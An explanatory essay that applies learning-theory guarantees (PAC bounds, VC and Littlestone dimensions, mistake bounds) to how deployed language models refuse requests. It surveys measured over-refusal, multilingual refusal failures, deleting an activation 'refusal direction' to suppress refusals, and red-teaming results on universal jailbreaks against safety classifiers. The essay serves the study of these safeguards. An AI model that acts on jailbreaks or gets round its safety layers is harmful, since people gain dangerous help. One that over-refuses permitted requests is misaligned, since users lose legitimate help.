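# What learning theory's guarantees say about the behaviour of deployed language models

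## Learning guarantees and deployed language models

Learning theory is the part of computer science and statistics that studies how well a program can learn a rule from examples, and how many examples it needs. Its results are theorems, which typically give a limit on the learner's errors under assumptions about the rule and where the examples come from. Much of the field goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which Valiant treated learning as the acquisition of knowledge without explicit programming and asked which classes of rules a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps.

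A language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Companies deploy these models as chatbots and inside other products, and train them to decline certain requests. Models trained this way also refuse some requests that the developer's policy permits (over-refusal), and some users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give a response its safety training should have prevented.

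Deciding what to refuse resembles a learning problem because it involves a rule, examples of the rule, and errors. Whether theorems about learning apply to deployed chatbots depends on each theorem's assumptions and on how the chatbots work.

### What a guarantee contains

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer chemistry questions, but to refuse those whose answers would help someone make a weapon or a poison. A rule is a function that labels every possible question "refuse" or "answer". The *concept class* is the set of rules that the developer assumes contains the correct one. To define a small class, experts could tag each question with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it names a toxic compound or asks for quantities, and the developer could assume that the correct rule refuses exactly when certain features are present and certain others are absent. In each rule, every feature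 is required, excluded or irrelevant, so the class holds 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion.

A *loss* assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average over random questions is the error rate. A developer who thinks leaking a synthesis route is worse than needlessly refusing a student could set the loss at 100 for the leak and 1 for the refusal.

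In the *realizable setting*, some rule in the class labels every example correctly. Suppose this holds, and the developer draws m questions at random from those that users ask, gets the correct labels from experts, and picks any rule in the class that fits all of them. The choice can go wrong only if a bad rule, one with an error rate above some tolerance ε, happened to fit the whole sample. A given bad rule labels one random question correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent questions with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Summing over a class of N rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most N·e^(−εm). To push that chance below δ, it is enough to have

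m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the 3.5 billion chemistry rules, with ε and δ both at 0.01, this gives about 2,660 labelled questions. With 99% probability over the draw of those questions, the chosen rule errs on at most 1% of new questions from the same source. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where δ governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately". Valiant also required the learner to finish computing in reasonable time, which the calculation above does not cover.

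Without the realizable assumption, a learner is only guaranteed to come within ε of the best rule in the class, however bad that rule is. The standard bound on the number of examples also rises from about 2,660 to about 545,000, because it now scales with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Every guarantee has the same four parts, and a change in any of them makes a different theorem.

| Part | In the PAC guarantee | For the chemistry rule |
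|---|---|---|
| Class of rules | A fixed set that contains an error-free rule | All rules that require some of the 20 features and exclude others |
| Assumption about data | Independent random draws from one source, in training and in use | Labelled questions sampled from those that users will ask |
| What counts as an error | A wrong label | Answering a forbidden question or refusing a permitted one |
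| Cases covered | The average over new inputs, with high probability over training samples | At most 1% of users' questions, with 99% confidence |

The last row is easy to misread, because a rule with an average error of 1% can still get one particular dangerous question wrong every time. Some guarantees cover every input, but they need different assumptions and proofs.

Counting the rules in a class stops working when the class is infinite. Suppose a program gives each question a hazard score, and a rule refuses every question above some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but the class of rules is still simple. The *VC dimension* (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures this simplicity. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A single question can be refused or answered, depending on the threshold.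 But no threshold refuses the lower-scoring of two questions and answers the higher-scoring one, so the VC dimension is 1. The class of rules that each refuse a single band of scores has VC dimension 2, because no band can include the lowest and highest of three scores without also including the middle one.

A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. About 530 random questions suffice for the threshold rule at the same 1% settings. Neural networks, which include language models, normally have a finite but enormous VC dimension. The theorem still applies to them, but its guarantee requires far more data than they need in practice. With a realistic amount of data, the bound is often *vacuous*, meaning true but uninformative, such as an error rate of at most 100%.

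### Random questions and chosen questions

A PAC guarantee assumes that nobody picks the examples with the learner's weaknesses in mind. Other theorems allow an adversary to choose each example after watching the learner. They give a mistake bound, which limits the total number of errors rather than the error rate.

If scores have unlimited precision, the class of threshold rules, which took 530 random questions to learn, has no finite mistake bound against an adversary. The adversary asks a question whose score lies halfway between the highest score known to be permitted and the lowest known to be forbidden, waits for the learner's label, and announces the opposite. Some threshold still fits every label announced so far, so the setting remains realizable, and the adversary can repeat this forever.

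Chatbot users fall somewhere between these two pictures. Most ask what they want to know, and a few look for weak points. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a guarantee is based on and the data a system receives in use. Suppose the chemistry rule errs on 1% of questions, all of them set in a fictional story. If a jailbreak forum makes that framing popular and half of all questions start to use it, the error rate can reach 50% even though the rule hasn't changed.

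A theorem also limits how much the error rate can rise when the source of questions changes. If the correct labels stay the same and no set of questions differs in probability by more than η between the old source and the new one, the error rate rises by at most η. This bound is useful when the source changes only slightly. But if a rule gets at most 1% of the old source's questions wrong, and an attacker sends only questions that it gets wrong, η is at least 0.99 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

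### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound guarantees good behaviour by limiting how many errors a learner makes. A lower bound shows that some failure must occur. Most lower bounds in learning theory are *worst-case*, meaning the learner fails on some instance, but not necessarily one that anyone encounters.

The no-free-lunch theorem is the standard example. Suppose a class contains every way of labelling 2,000 yes-or-no chemistry questions. A learner trains on 1,000 random draws from these questions, so it sees at most half of them. On an unseen question, any answer is wrong under half of the labellings. The learner's error rate, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least a quarter, so its expected error is at least that high on some labelling. On that labelling, it errs on an eighth or more of the questions with probability at least one in seven.

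This holds for every learning algorithm, but the bad labelling depends on the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't show whether a real chemistry policy resembles it. A real policy has structure (questions about nerve agents tend to get the same label), and a learner that exploits the structure may do very well. An argument from a worst-case lower bound to a claim about a chatbot therefore has to show that the real policy resembles the bad labelling.

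Other lower bounds do apply to deployed language models. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 biology prompts in three tiers: topics that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, thinks developers should restrict, topics they should open to verified researchers, and topics they should open to everyone. A chemistry question could belong in a similar middle tier. If 30% of the people who send it should get a refusal and the rest an answer, then any fixed rule that uses only the text errs on at least 30% of those requests. More data or a better algorithm can't lower that minimum, so the developer has to give the rule more information, such as who is asking.

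### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a student using a homework app asks which gas forms when bleach is mixed with an acidic cleaner. Most people who ask this are asking about safety. The app sends the model this question preceded by a *system prompt*, a text in which the app's developer describes the model's task, such as tutoring secondary-school chemistry.

A *safety classifier*, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not, may check the question before the language model responds. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) says the label can inform a decision to allow, block, log, reroute or escalate the request. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), the most common arrangement is to block a harmful request and return a fixed refusal, so the language model never receives the question. Alternatives are to let the model respond with an added cautionary prompt, or to rewrite a harmful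 response afterwards.

If the question gets through, it reaches a model trained in two stages. *Pretraining* adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The model learns most of its chemistry at this stage, including the dangerous parts. *Safety training* then adjusts the weights further, so that the model refuses or answers safely where the policy requires it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents this for a model released in September 2026. (GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).) OpenAI kept Astra's biological and chemical safety training separate from the training of its classifiers to make the failures of the two layers less correlated.

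A further classifier may check the draft response before the student receives an answer, a refusal, or something in between. Such layering has become the usual approach because, according to the consensus reported in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), training the model is not enough to secure the system. A refusal can therefore come from more than one layer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of refusal behaviour, distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the interface through which other programs reach the model.

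Because a deployed product has several layers, a guarantee for one component does not guarantee the behaviour of the whole product. In one test, *SEA-SafeguardBench* replaces the safety classifier with an oracle that simulates perfect detection. Better detection made the system safer but was not enough to make it both safe and useful.

### The four parts in practice

The developer of a language model has no list of candidate rules like the one the developer of the toy chemistry rule could write down. Defining the class as everything the network can compute under some setting of its weights would not be enough, because the weights alone do not determine what the product refuses. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers to approved organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra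 and no additional training. Yet it refused 9.4% of the questions on a biological-risk test, while Astra refused 29.2%. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) cautions that system prompts and safety layers can also change the behaviour of Meta's Llama 4 models from one deployment to the next.

The realizable assumption, that an error-free rule exists for the learner to find, may also be false. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two AI judges from different model families. They agreed closely on which responses were over-refusals but differed substantially on which ones complied with a harmful request. A developer who relies on such labels therefore cannot take the assumption for granted. The disagreement does not refute it, though, because one of the judges may be wrong.

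The assumption about the data looks less plausible. For Astra's biological and chemical safety training, OpenAI combined production examples with synthetic and semi-synthetic ones seeded from threat scenarios. That is reasonable if dangerous requests are rare, but the resulting data are not a random sample of what users ask. Some users also adapt, and OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns.

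The deployed system also changes over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives. An error rate computed in July no longer described the product, whether the change was a new policy or a better fit to the old one. Changes can also come unannounced. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

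Developers partly choose what counts as an error. OpenAI scores unsafe answers and over-refusals separately, which amounts to a loss with two components. A yes-or-no label fits less well when a response refuses half of a request or complies indirectly. An error rate per question also misses harm that no single response contains. OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. A chemistry student's ten innocent questions could also add up to something harmful.

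Published test results usually describe neither average performance in the PAC sense nor performance on every input. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also runs the test on the model without the surrounding safeguards. The figures are useful for comparing one model with the next. To turn them into a guarantee, someone would have to specify a class of rules, a source of data, a loss and a range of cases, and show that the deployed system fits all four. Learning theory offers many combinations of these parts, some much less demanding than the PAC version, but it remains to be shown which of them have assumptions that a system like this one meets.

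## What has been measured about refusals and their failures

A theorem about refusals is useful only if it fits how models behave, and researchers have measured a good deal of that behaviour since 2025. The language of the request has one of the largest effects they found.

### Refusal across languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave the same prompts in 23 languages to three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Each language had 572 harmful test prompts and 500 harmless ones, machine-translated from English. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a rough proxy for how much of each language the models saw in training. They classed ten languages with more than 1% of the archive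 as high-resource and six with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource.

With one answer per prompt, the models refused on average 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven mid-resource languages, and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. Gemma's refusal rate fell least from the high-resource to the low-resource languages, from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones, so a prompt's harmfulness did not appear to make it more likely to refuse.

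A low refusal rate doesn't mean that the models gave useful help, because the AI judge that labelled the answers was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals. Qwen scored 26.2% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Amharic, about what guessing would achieve, so many of its non-refusals may have been useless.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. To distinguish these cases, Aziz and colleagues looked at *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's harmfulness score measures how far its activations lie along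 that direction.

This direction helps to cause refusals. Deleting it at a middle layer cut refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages not used to compute it. In most languages, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in several cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall. If a model refuses only above a certain score, many of these prompts will fall below it, even though they score higher than harmless prompts in the same language.

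The researchers then trained a classifier on similar scores and set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. When the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added the direction to the model's activations; otherwise they removed it. The refusal rate for harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

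The remaining failures differed between models. Qwen still answered 1,281 harmful prompts, and the classifier had correctly labelled 869 of them (67.8%), so for most of Qwen's failures a correct label and a push towards refusal were not enough to make it refuse. For Gemma, that share was only 6.3%, and nearly all the harmful prompts it still answered were ones the classifier had mistaken for harmless. These look more like failures to recognise harm, which makes the paper's title too strong for Gemma. The more careful conclusion in the text is that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. Whether the models "recognise" harm is still debatable, since a classifier may extract information that the model barely uses.

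In all three models, the prompts on which the intervention failed had smaller average margins (distances between their scores and the classifier's threshold) than those on which it succeeded. In Gemma, the harmful prompts that still went unrefused had an average margin of 0.276, against 0.551 for those that the intervention corrected. Harmless prompts that Gemma newly refused averaged 0.353, against 1.120 for those it continued to answer. The gaps were smaller in the other two models. A slightly misplaced threshold would produce errors like these, because moving a threshold slightly changes only the labels of prompts close to it. It would not explain most of Qwen's remaining failures, where the label was already right.

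### Adding a safety classifier

The three open models in this study ran without safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two such classifiers built at Anthropic, one for prompts and one for responses. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a domain. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports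 contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

The prototype was also close to unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, trained on the same list of forbidden content, refused about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this increase as not statistically significant. That version also reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

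Unlike those prompts, people can adapt to the classifiers' decisions. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the week, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the older design with three newer ones. The *exchange classifier* reads each response together with its prompt. The *two-stage cascade* screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production version replaces that first classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, much as Aziz and colleagues did. A "high-risk vulnerability" in this comparison is an attack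 that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red teamers' attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Users' queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
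| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

For any one classifier, a stricter threshold blocks more harm and refuses more harmless requests. The first two rows show that a better classifier can block more harm while refusing fewer harmless requests, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed.

The single vulnerability found in the last row's 198,000 attempts is not evidence of further progress, because at the cascade's rate that many attempts would find 1.7 on average. The questions, bounties and guarded models also changed between some of the tests, which weakens the comparison. None of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

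Cunningham and colleagues also compare the production version's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%. But their rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop does not come from the new architecture. They had set the rebuilt classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, a tighter limit than in the earlier paper.

These percentages are not strictly over-refusal rates, because they count every refused query, including those that should have been refused, and divide by all queries, most of which presumably have nothing to do with weapons. A chemistry student will likely get more refusals than the average suggests, since Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions.

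### Hours of expert effort

Another way to measure a safeguard is to time how long experts need to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of government testing of more than 30 AI systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which matches that ratio.

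The gain does not extend to everything a model should refuse. Davies estimated that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. He also found that capability benchmark scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), and he credits the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards. That result is hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts safer refusals simply because a model learns better in general.

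The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute still took only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cybersecurity queries that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version than the one the public received.

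An effort figure depends heavily on whose hours it includes. The person who found the only vulnerability in Anthropic's production version needed 30 hours, but all the participants together spent about 1,736. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who failed, while the total includes beginners whose hours are little guide to what an expert would need. The institute's 40-fold rise is based on just two models, and another team might have found either jailbreak sooner or later than the institute's testers did.

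Two test conditions made the public challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have patched them.

A successful jailbreak may also yield worse answers than the unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kinds that had got past the older classifiers. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%.

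### Why the rates do not compare

The February 2025 challenge produced one universal jailbreak, which is one per 339 participants, per about 3,700 hours, or per 300,000 chat interactions. Converting one of these rates into another for a different group of attackers requires knowing how skilled those attackers are and how often each of them tries.

Even two success rates over the same unit can have different ceilings. Sharma and colleagues report success rates of about 14% and 86% for jailbreaks against versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had safety training but no classifiers. The lower figure comes from a random sample of the red teamers' prompts. A model without any safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of that sample, probably because the red teamers had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Before measuring the higher figure, the researchers removed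 prompts that had failed against an unrestricted model, so the ceiling was close to 100%. They also required less detail for an attack to count as successful in that test.

The choice of harmful prompts affects the refusal rate just as much. Gemma refused 70.3% of the translated prompts in low-resource languages, but only 14.9% of those in IndoSafety, a test that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related regional languages. IndoSafety covers subjects such as religious tensions and misleading information, where requests often sound less openly criminal. The languages differ too, so the gap can't be attributed to subject matter alone.

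A higher refusal rate isn't always better. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused far fewer biological-risk questions than GPT-6 Astra, presumably by design, since only approved organisations can use it. OpenAI built Astra's main safety benchmark from earlier models' failures, so Astra's error rates on it probably overstate how often ordinary users encounter errors.

All of these tests use only some of the possible wordings of a request. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each of their ordinary requests and compared the models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 54.9% on the best wording of each request and 9.4% on the worst. The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. The study measured the quality of answers, not refusals, but if refusals vary in a similar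 way, a test with one wording per request will miss many of a model's failures.

### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Aziz and colleagues checked their AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels on 600 answers in the six low-resource languages. The labels matched on 92.5% of the answers, ranging from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.787. The judge labelled 146 answers as refusals, and the humans labelled 127. Of the 45 disagreements, 32 were answers that only the judge labelled as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages may be slightly lower than the already low rates reported.

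In the public challenge, Anthropic's automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that correcting these refusals would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. Grading was a larger problem in the earlier bounty programme. Sharma and colleagues concluded that its most successful red teamers had mainly exploited the grading rubric, and that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unrestricted model's.

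The definitions of failure also differ. If a model answers a forbidden question with a warning and a third of the relevant detail, the answer is a non-refusal, and therefore a failure, under the rules Aziz and colleagues gave their judge. In Anthropic's bounty programme it would count as a successful defence, because it contains less than half of the detail.

Changing the judge can change a measured refusal rate more than changing the model. Aziz and colleagues had two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, relabel answers that GPT-4o-mini had already judged. With Qwen3Guard's labels, the refusal rate for harmful prompts rose by only a few points on average in both high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups remained. PolyGuard doesn't cover the low-resource languages, but in some others it disagreed sharply with GPT-4o-mini. For the same Korean answers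 from Llama, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 50.5% with GPT-4o-mini's labels, 57.5% with Qwen3Guard's and 95.6% with PolyGuard's. The human audit did not include Korean, so it can't show which judge is most accurate there. A guarantee that Llama refuses at least 90% of these prompts would be true only with PolyGuard's labels.

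## How mistake bounds work and why they are hard to compute

Mistake bounds avoid the problem of disagreeing judges by assuming that someone reveals the correct label after every prediction. Littlestone (1988) set out the standard version in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. In each trial, the learner receives one example, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. Each wrong prediction counts as one mistake.

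In the case of refusals, a request arrives, a program refuses or answers it, and an expert then says what the program should have done. There is no separate training phase, so mistakes count from the first request. The program is given the class of candidate rules, and one rule in the class produces all the correct labels (the realizable setting). An adversary can choose any requests in any order, and a mistake bound has to hold for every such sequence.

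The bound limits how many mistakes a program makes in total, but not when it makes them. As Littlestone points out, an adversary can repeat one request any number of times before moving on to unfamiliar ones. A program with a bound of ten could make nine mistakes in its first week and the tenth years later.

### The halving algorithm

If the class is finite, a simple learner has a good mistake bound. It keeps a list of all rules that fit every label so far and predicts what the majority of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the listed rules were wrong too, and the learner deletes them. After k mistakes, a list that started with N rules has at most N/2^k left. The correct rule always stays on the list, so N/2^k is at least 1, and k is at most log2 N.

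The chemistry class from earlier has 20 features and therefore 3^20 rules, so the halving learner makes at most 31 mistakes, however many questions arrive. The PAC guarantee for the same class allowed an error rate of 1%, which would be 10,000 mistakes in a million questions. The halving learner does better partly because it gets a correction after every question, while the PAC learner stops learning once its training data run out.

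The number of rules can greatly overstate how hard a class is to learn. Suppose there are a million questions and a million rules, each of which forbids answering exactly one question. The halving bound is 19 mistakes, but a learner that answers every question until it is corrected makes at most one, because the correction identifies the rule.

### Mistake trees

The best possible bound depends on what an adversary can do with the class, and a *mistake tree* is a plan for the adversary. The top of the tree is a request with two branches, one for each label that could be correct, and each branch leads to another request with two branches. In a complete tree of depth k, every path from top to bottom passes through k requests, and some rule in the class gives exactly the labels along that path. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree.

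The adversary presents the request at the top of the tree, waits for the prediction, announces the opposite label, and follows the branch for that label to the next request. After k requests, the learner has made k mistakes, and some rule still fits every label the adversary announced. Therefore, a deterministic learner, which always makes the same prediction after the same history, can't have a mistake bound below the Littlestone dimension.

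Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* achieves this bound exactly. It keeps the same list as the halving algorithm and splits it into the rules that would refuse the current request and those that would answer it. It then computes the Littlestone dimension of each side and predicts the label of the side with the larger dimension, whereas the halving algorithm counts the rules on each side.

Suppose the current list has dimension d. If both sides also had dimension d, joining their two trees beneath the current request would form a complete tree of depth d + 1, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one side has a dimension below d. A mistake leaves the learner with the side of smaller (or equal) dimension, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0 only one rule is left, and the learner makes no further mistakes. The total number of mistakes is therefore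 at most the dimension of the original class.

Littlestone gives an example with eight questions and nine rules in which the Standard Optimal Algorithm beats halving. Five of the rules each refuse only one question, a different one of the first five. The other four all refuse question six and differ only on questions seven and eight, which they label in all four possible ways. If question six comes first, halving answers it, because five of the nine rules do. If that is wrong, four rules remain, and the adversary can force two more mistakes with questions seven and eight, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm compares dimensions instead. The group of five has dimension 1 and the group of four has dimension 2, so it refuses question six. If that is wrong, it can make only one more mistake, for a total of two.

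### A threshold on 1,023 severity levels

Suppose each request carries a severity level from 1 to 1,023, and the correct rule refuses every request above some unknown threshold. The threshold can be any whole number from 0 (refuse everything) to 1,023 (refuse nothing), so there are 1,024 possible rules. As with the hazard scores earlier, the VC dimension is 1.

This class is easy to learn from random examples. A cautious learner refuses everything above the highest level it has seen labelled as permitted, so it errs only on permitted requests between that level and the true threshold. Consider the band of levels just below the true threshold that accounts for 5% of requests. If at least one training example falls in this band, the learner's error rate is at most 5%. The chance that m random examples all miss the band is 0.95^m, which drops below 5% at m = 59. So about 60 labelled requests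 are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. A learner that picks another threshold consistent with the examples might err on either side, and needs about 72. Neither figure depends on the number of severity levels.

An adversary starts with a request at level 512. If the program refuses it, the adversary announces that the request was permitted, which leaves the 512 thresholds from 512 to 1,023. The adversary then asks about level 768. If the program answers, the adversary announces that it should have refused, which leaves 256 thresholds. Each further request halves the number, so one threshold is left after ten mistakes. The halving bound is also log2 1,024 = 10, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly 10.

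The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension differ in when the requests are chosen. For the VC dimension, we fix a set of requests and then ask whether the class can label them in every possible way. The Littlestone dimension uses a mistake tree, where the next request can depend on the labels so far. Fixing the requests in advance is a special case of this, so the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension.

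Ten mistakes are not many if the program serves a million requests. The adversary's requests are also the most informative ones possible for the program, which knows the rule exactly after the tenth mistake. The program can lower the expected number of mistakes by making some choices at random. Moran and co-authors proved that the best expected number for a learner that flips coins is half the greatest average depth of a mistake tree, where the average is over random paths and the branches may differ in length. For the 1,024 thresholds this is five, provided the adversary can't see the coin flips in advance.

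If severity is a real number, as with the hazard scores, the adversary can force mistakes forever, though about 60 random examples are still enough for the PAC guarantee. But a score stored as a 32-bit number has at most about 4.3 billion values, so the adversary can force at most 32 mistakes.

Endless mistakes also require an adversary that sees the learner's earlier predictions, or can work them out, before picking each request. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) studies a setting in which the learner sees the whole list of requests, without labels, before it starts. Real-valued thresholds can label a list of T requests in at most T + 1 ways, and halving over these labellings makes at most log2(T + 1) mistakes, which is again ten for 1,023 requests.

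The realizable assumption matters more than the precision of the scores. If the expert is inconsistent and no threshold fits all the labels, the mistakes can continue without limit. Theorists then measure *regret*, the learner's mistakes minus those of the best rule in the class. Attias and colleagues note that the Littlestone dimension also determines the lowest achievable regret. For a class of dimension d, this regret grows roughly as √(dT) over T requests. With ten thousand requests and d = 10, a learner might make around 300 more mistakes than the best threshold.

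### Computing the dimension

The Standard Optimal Algorithm needs the Littlestone dimension of two sets of rules at every request. We can find it for thresholds with a short argument, but a general algorithm has to compute it for any class it is given. In the simplest version of this problem, the input is a table of the whole class, with a row for each request, a column for each rule, and an entry that shows whether the rule refuses the request. Usually, n denotes the size of the table.

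*Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017) describes a recursive method for computing the Littlestone dimension. If some rules refuse a request and others answer it, the deepest complete tree with that request at the top has depth 1 plus the smaller of the two groups' dimensions. The method tries every request at the top and keeps the greatest depth. With R requests and N rules, it decides whether the dimension is at most d in time proportional to N·(2R)^d. The dimension is never more than log2 N, so the total time is n^O(log n). This is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it eventually exceeds every polynomial in n but grows much more slowly than an exponential.

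It can still be impractical, since the formula gives about 10^36 steps for the table of 1,024 thresholds and d = 10. The question is whether another general method is much faster.

All the theorems that rule this out rely on unproved assumptions about other problems. One such problem is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of values for N yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3SAT takes exponential time in N. The randomized version also covers algorithms that make random choices, and Gap-ETH is the corresponding conjecture for a version of 3SAT that only requires telling satisfiable lists from those far from satisfiable. The *Planted Clique Hypothesis* is the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether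 someone has hidden a large group of points, all connected to each other, in a random network. The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis also rules out somewhat slower algorithms.

Moti Frances and Ami Litman proved the first hardness result in 1998, according to *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022). They showed that computing the Littlestone dimension exactly is at least as hard as any problem in a class called LOGNP. This class resembles NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, but its problems have much shorter solutions. Later hardness theorems also cover approximations.

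| Result | Assumption | Accuracy | Running time ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frances and Litman, 1998 | ETH | Exact value | n^o(log n) |
| Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017 | Randomized ETH | Within a factor of 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0 | Substantially below n^(log n); the proven minimum is n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) |
| Manurangsi, 2022 | Planted Clique | Within any constant factor | Polynomial |
| Manurangsi, 2022 | Strongish Planted Clique | Within any constant factor | n^o(log n) |
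| Manurangsi, 2022 | Gap-ETH or Strongish Planted Clique | Within a factor of o(log n) | Polynomial |

The notation o(log n) means a function that grows more slowly than log n. The limit in the last row is close to the worst possible. Any class with at least two rules has a dimension between 1 and log2 N, so a program that always outputs 1 is off by at most a factor of log2 N. Under either assumption, no polynomial-time program does substantially better than this on every table.

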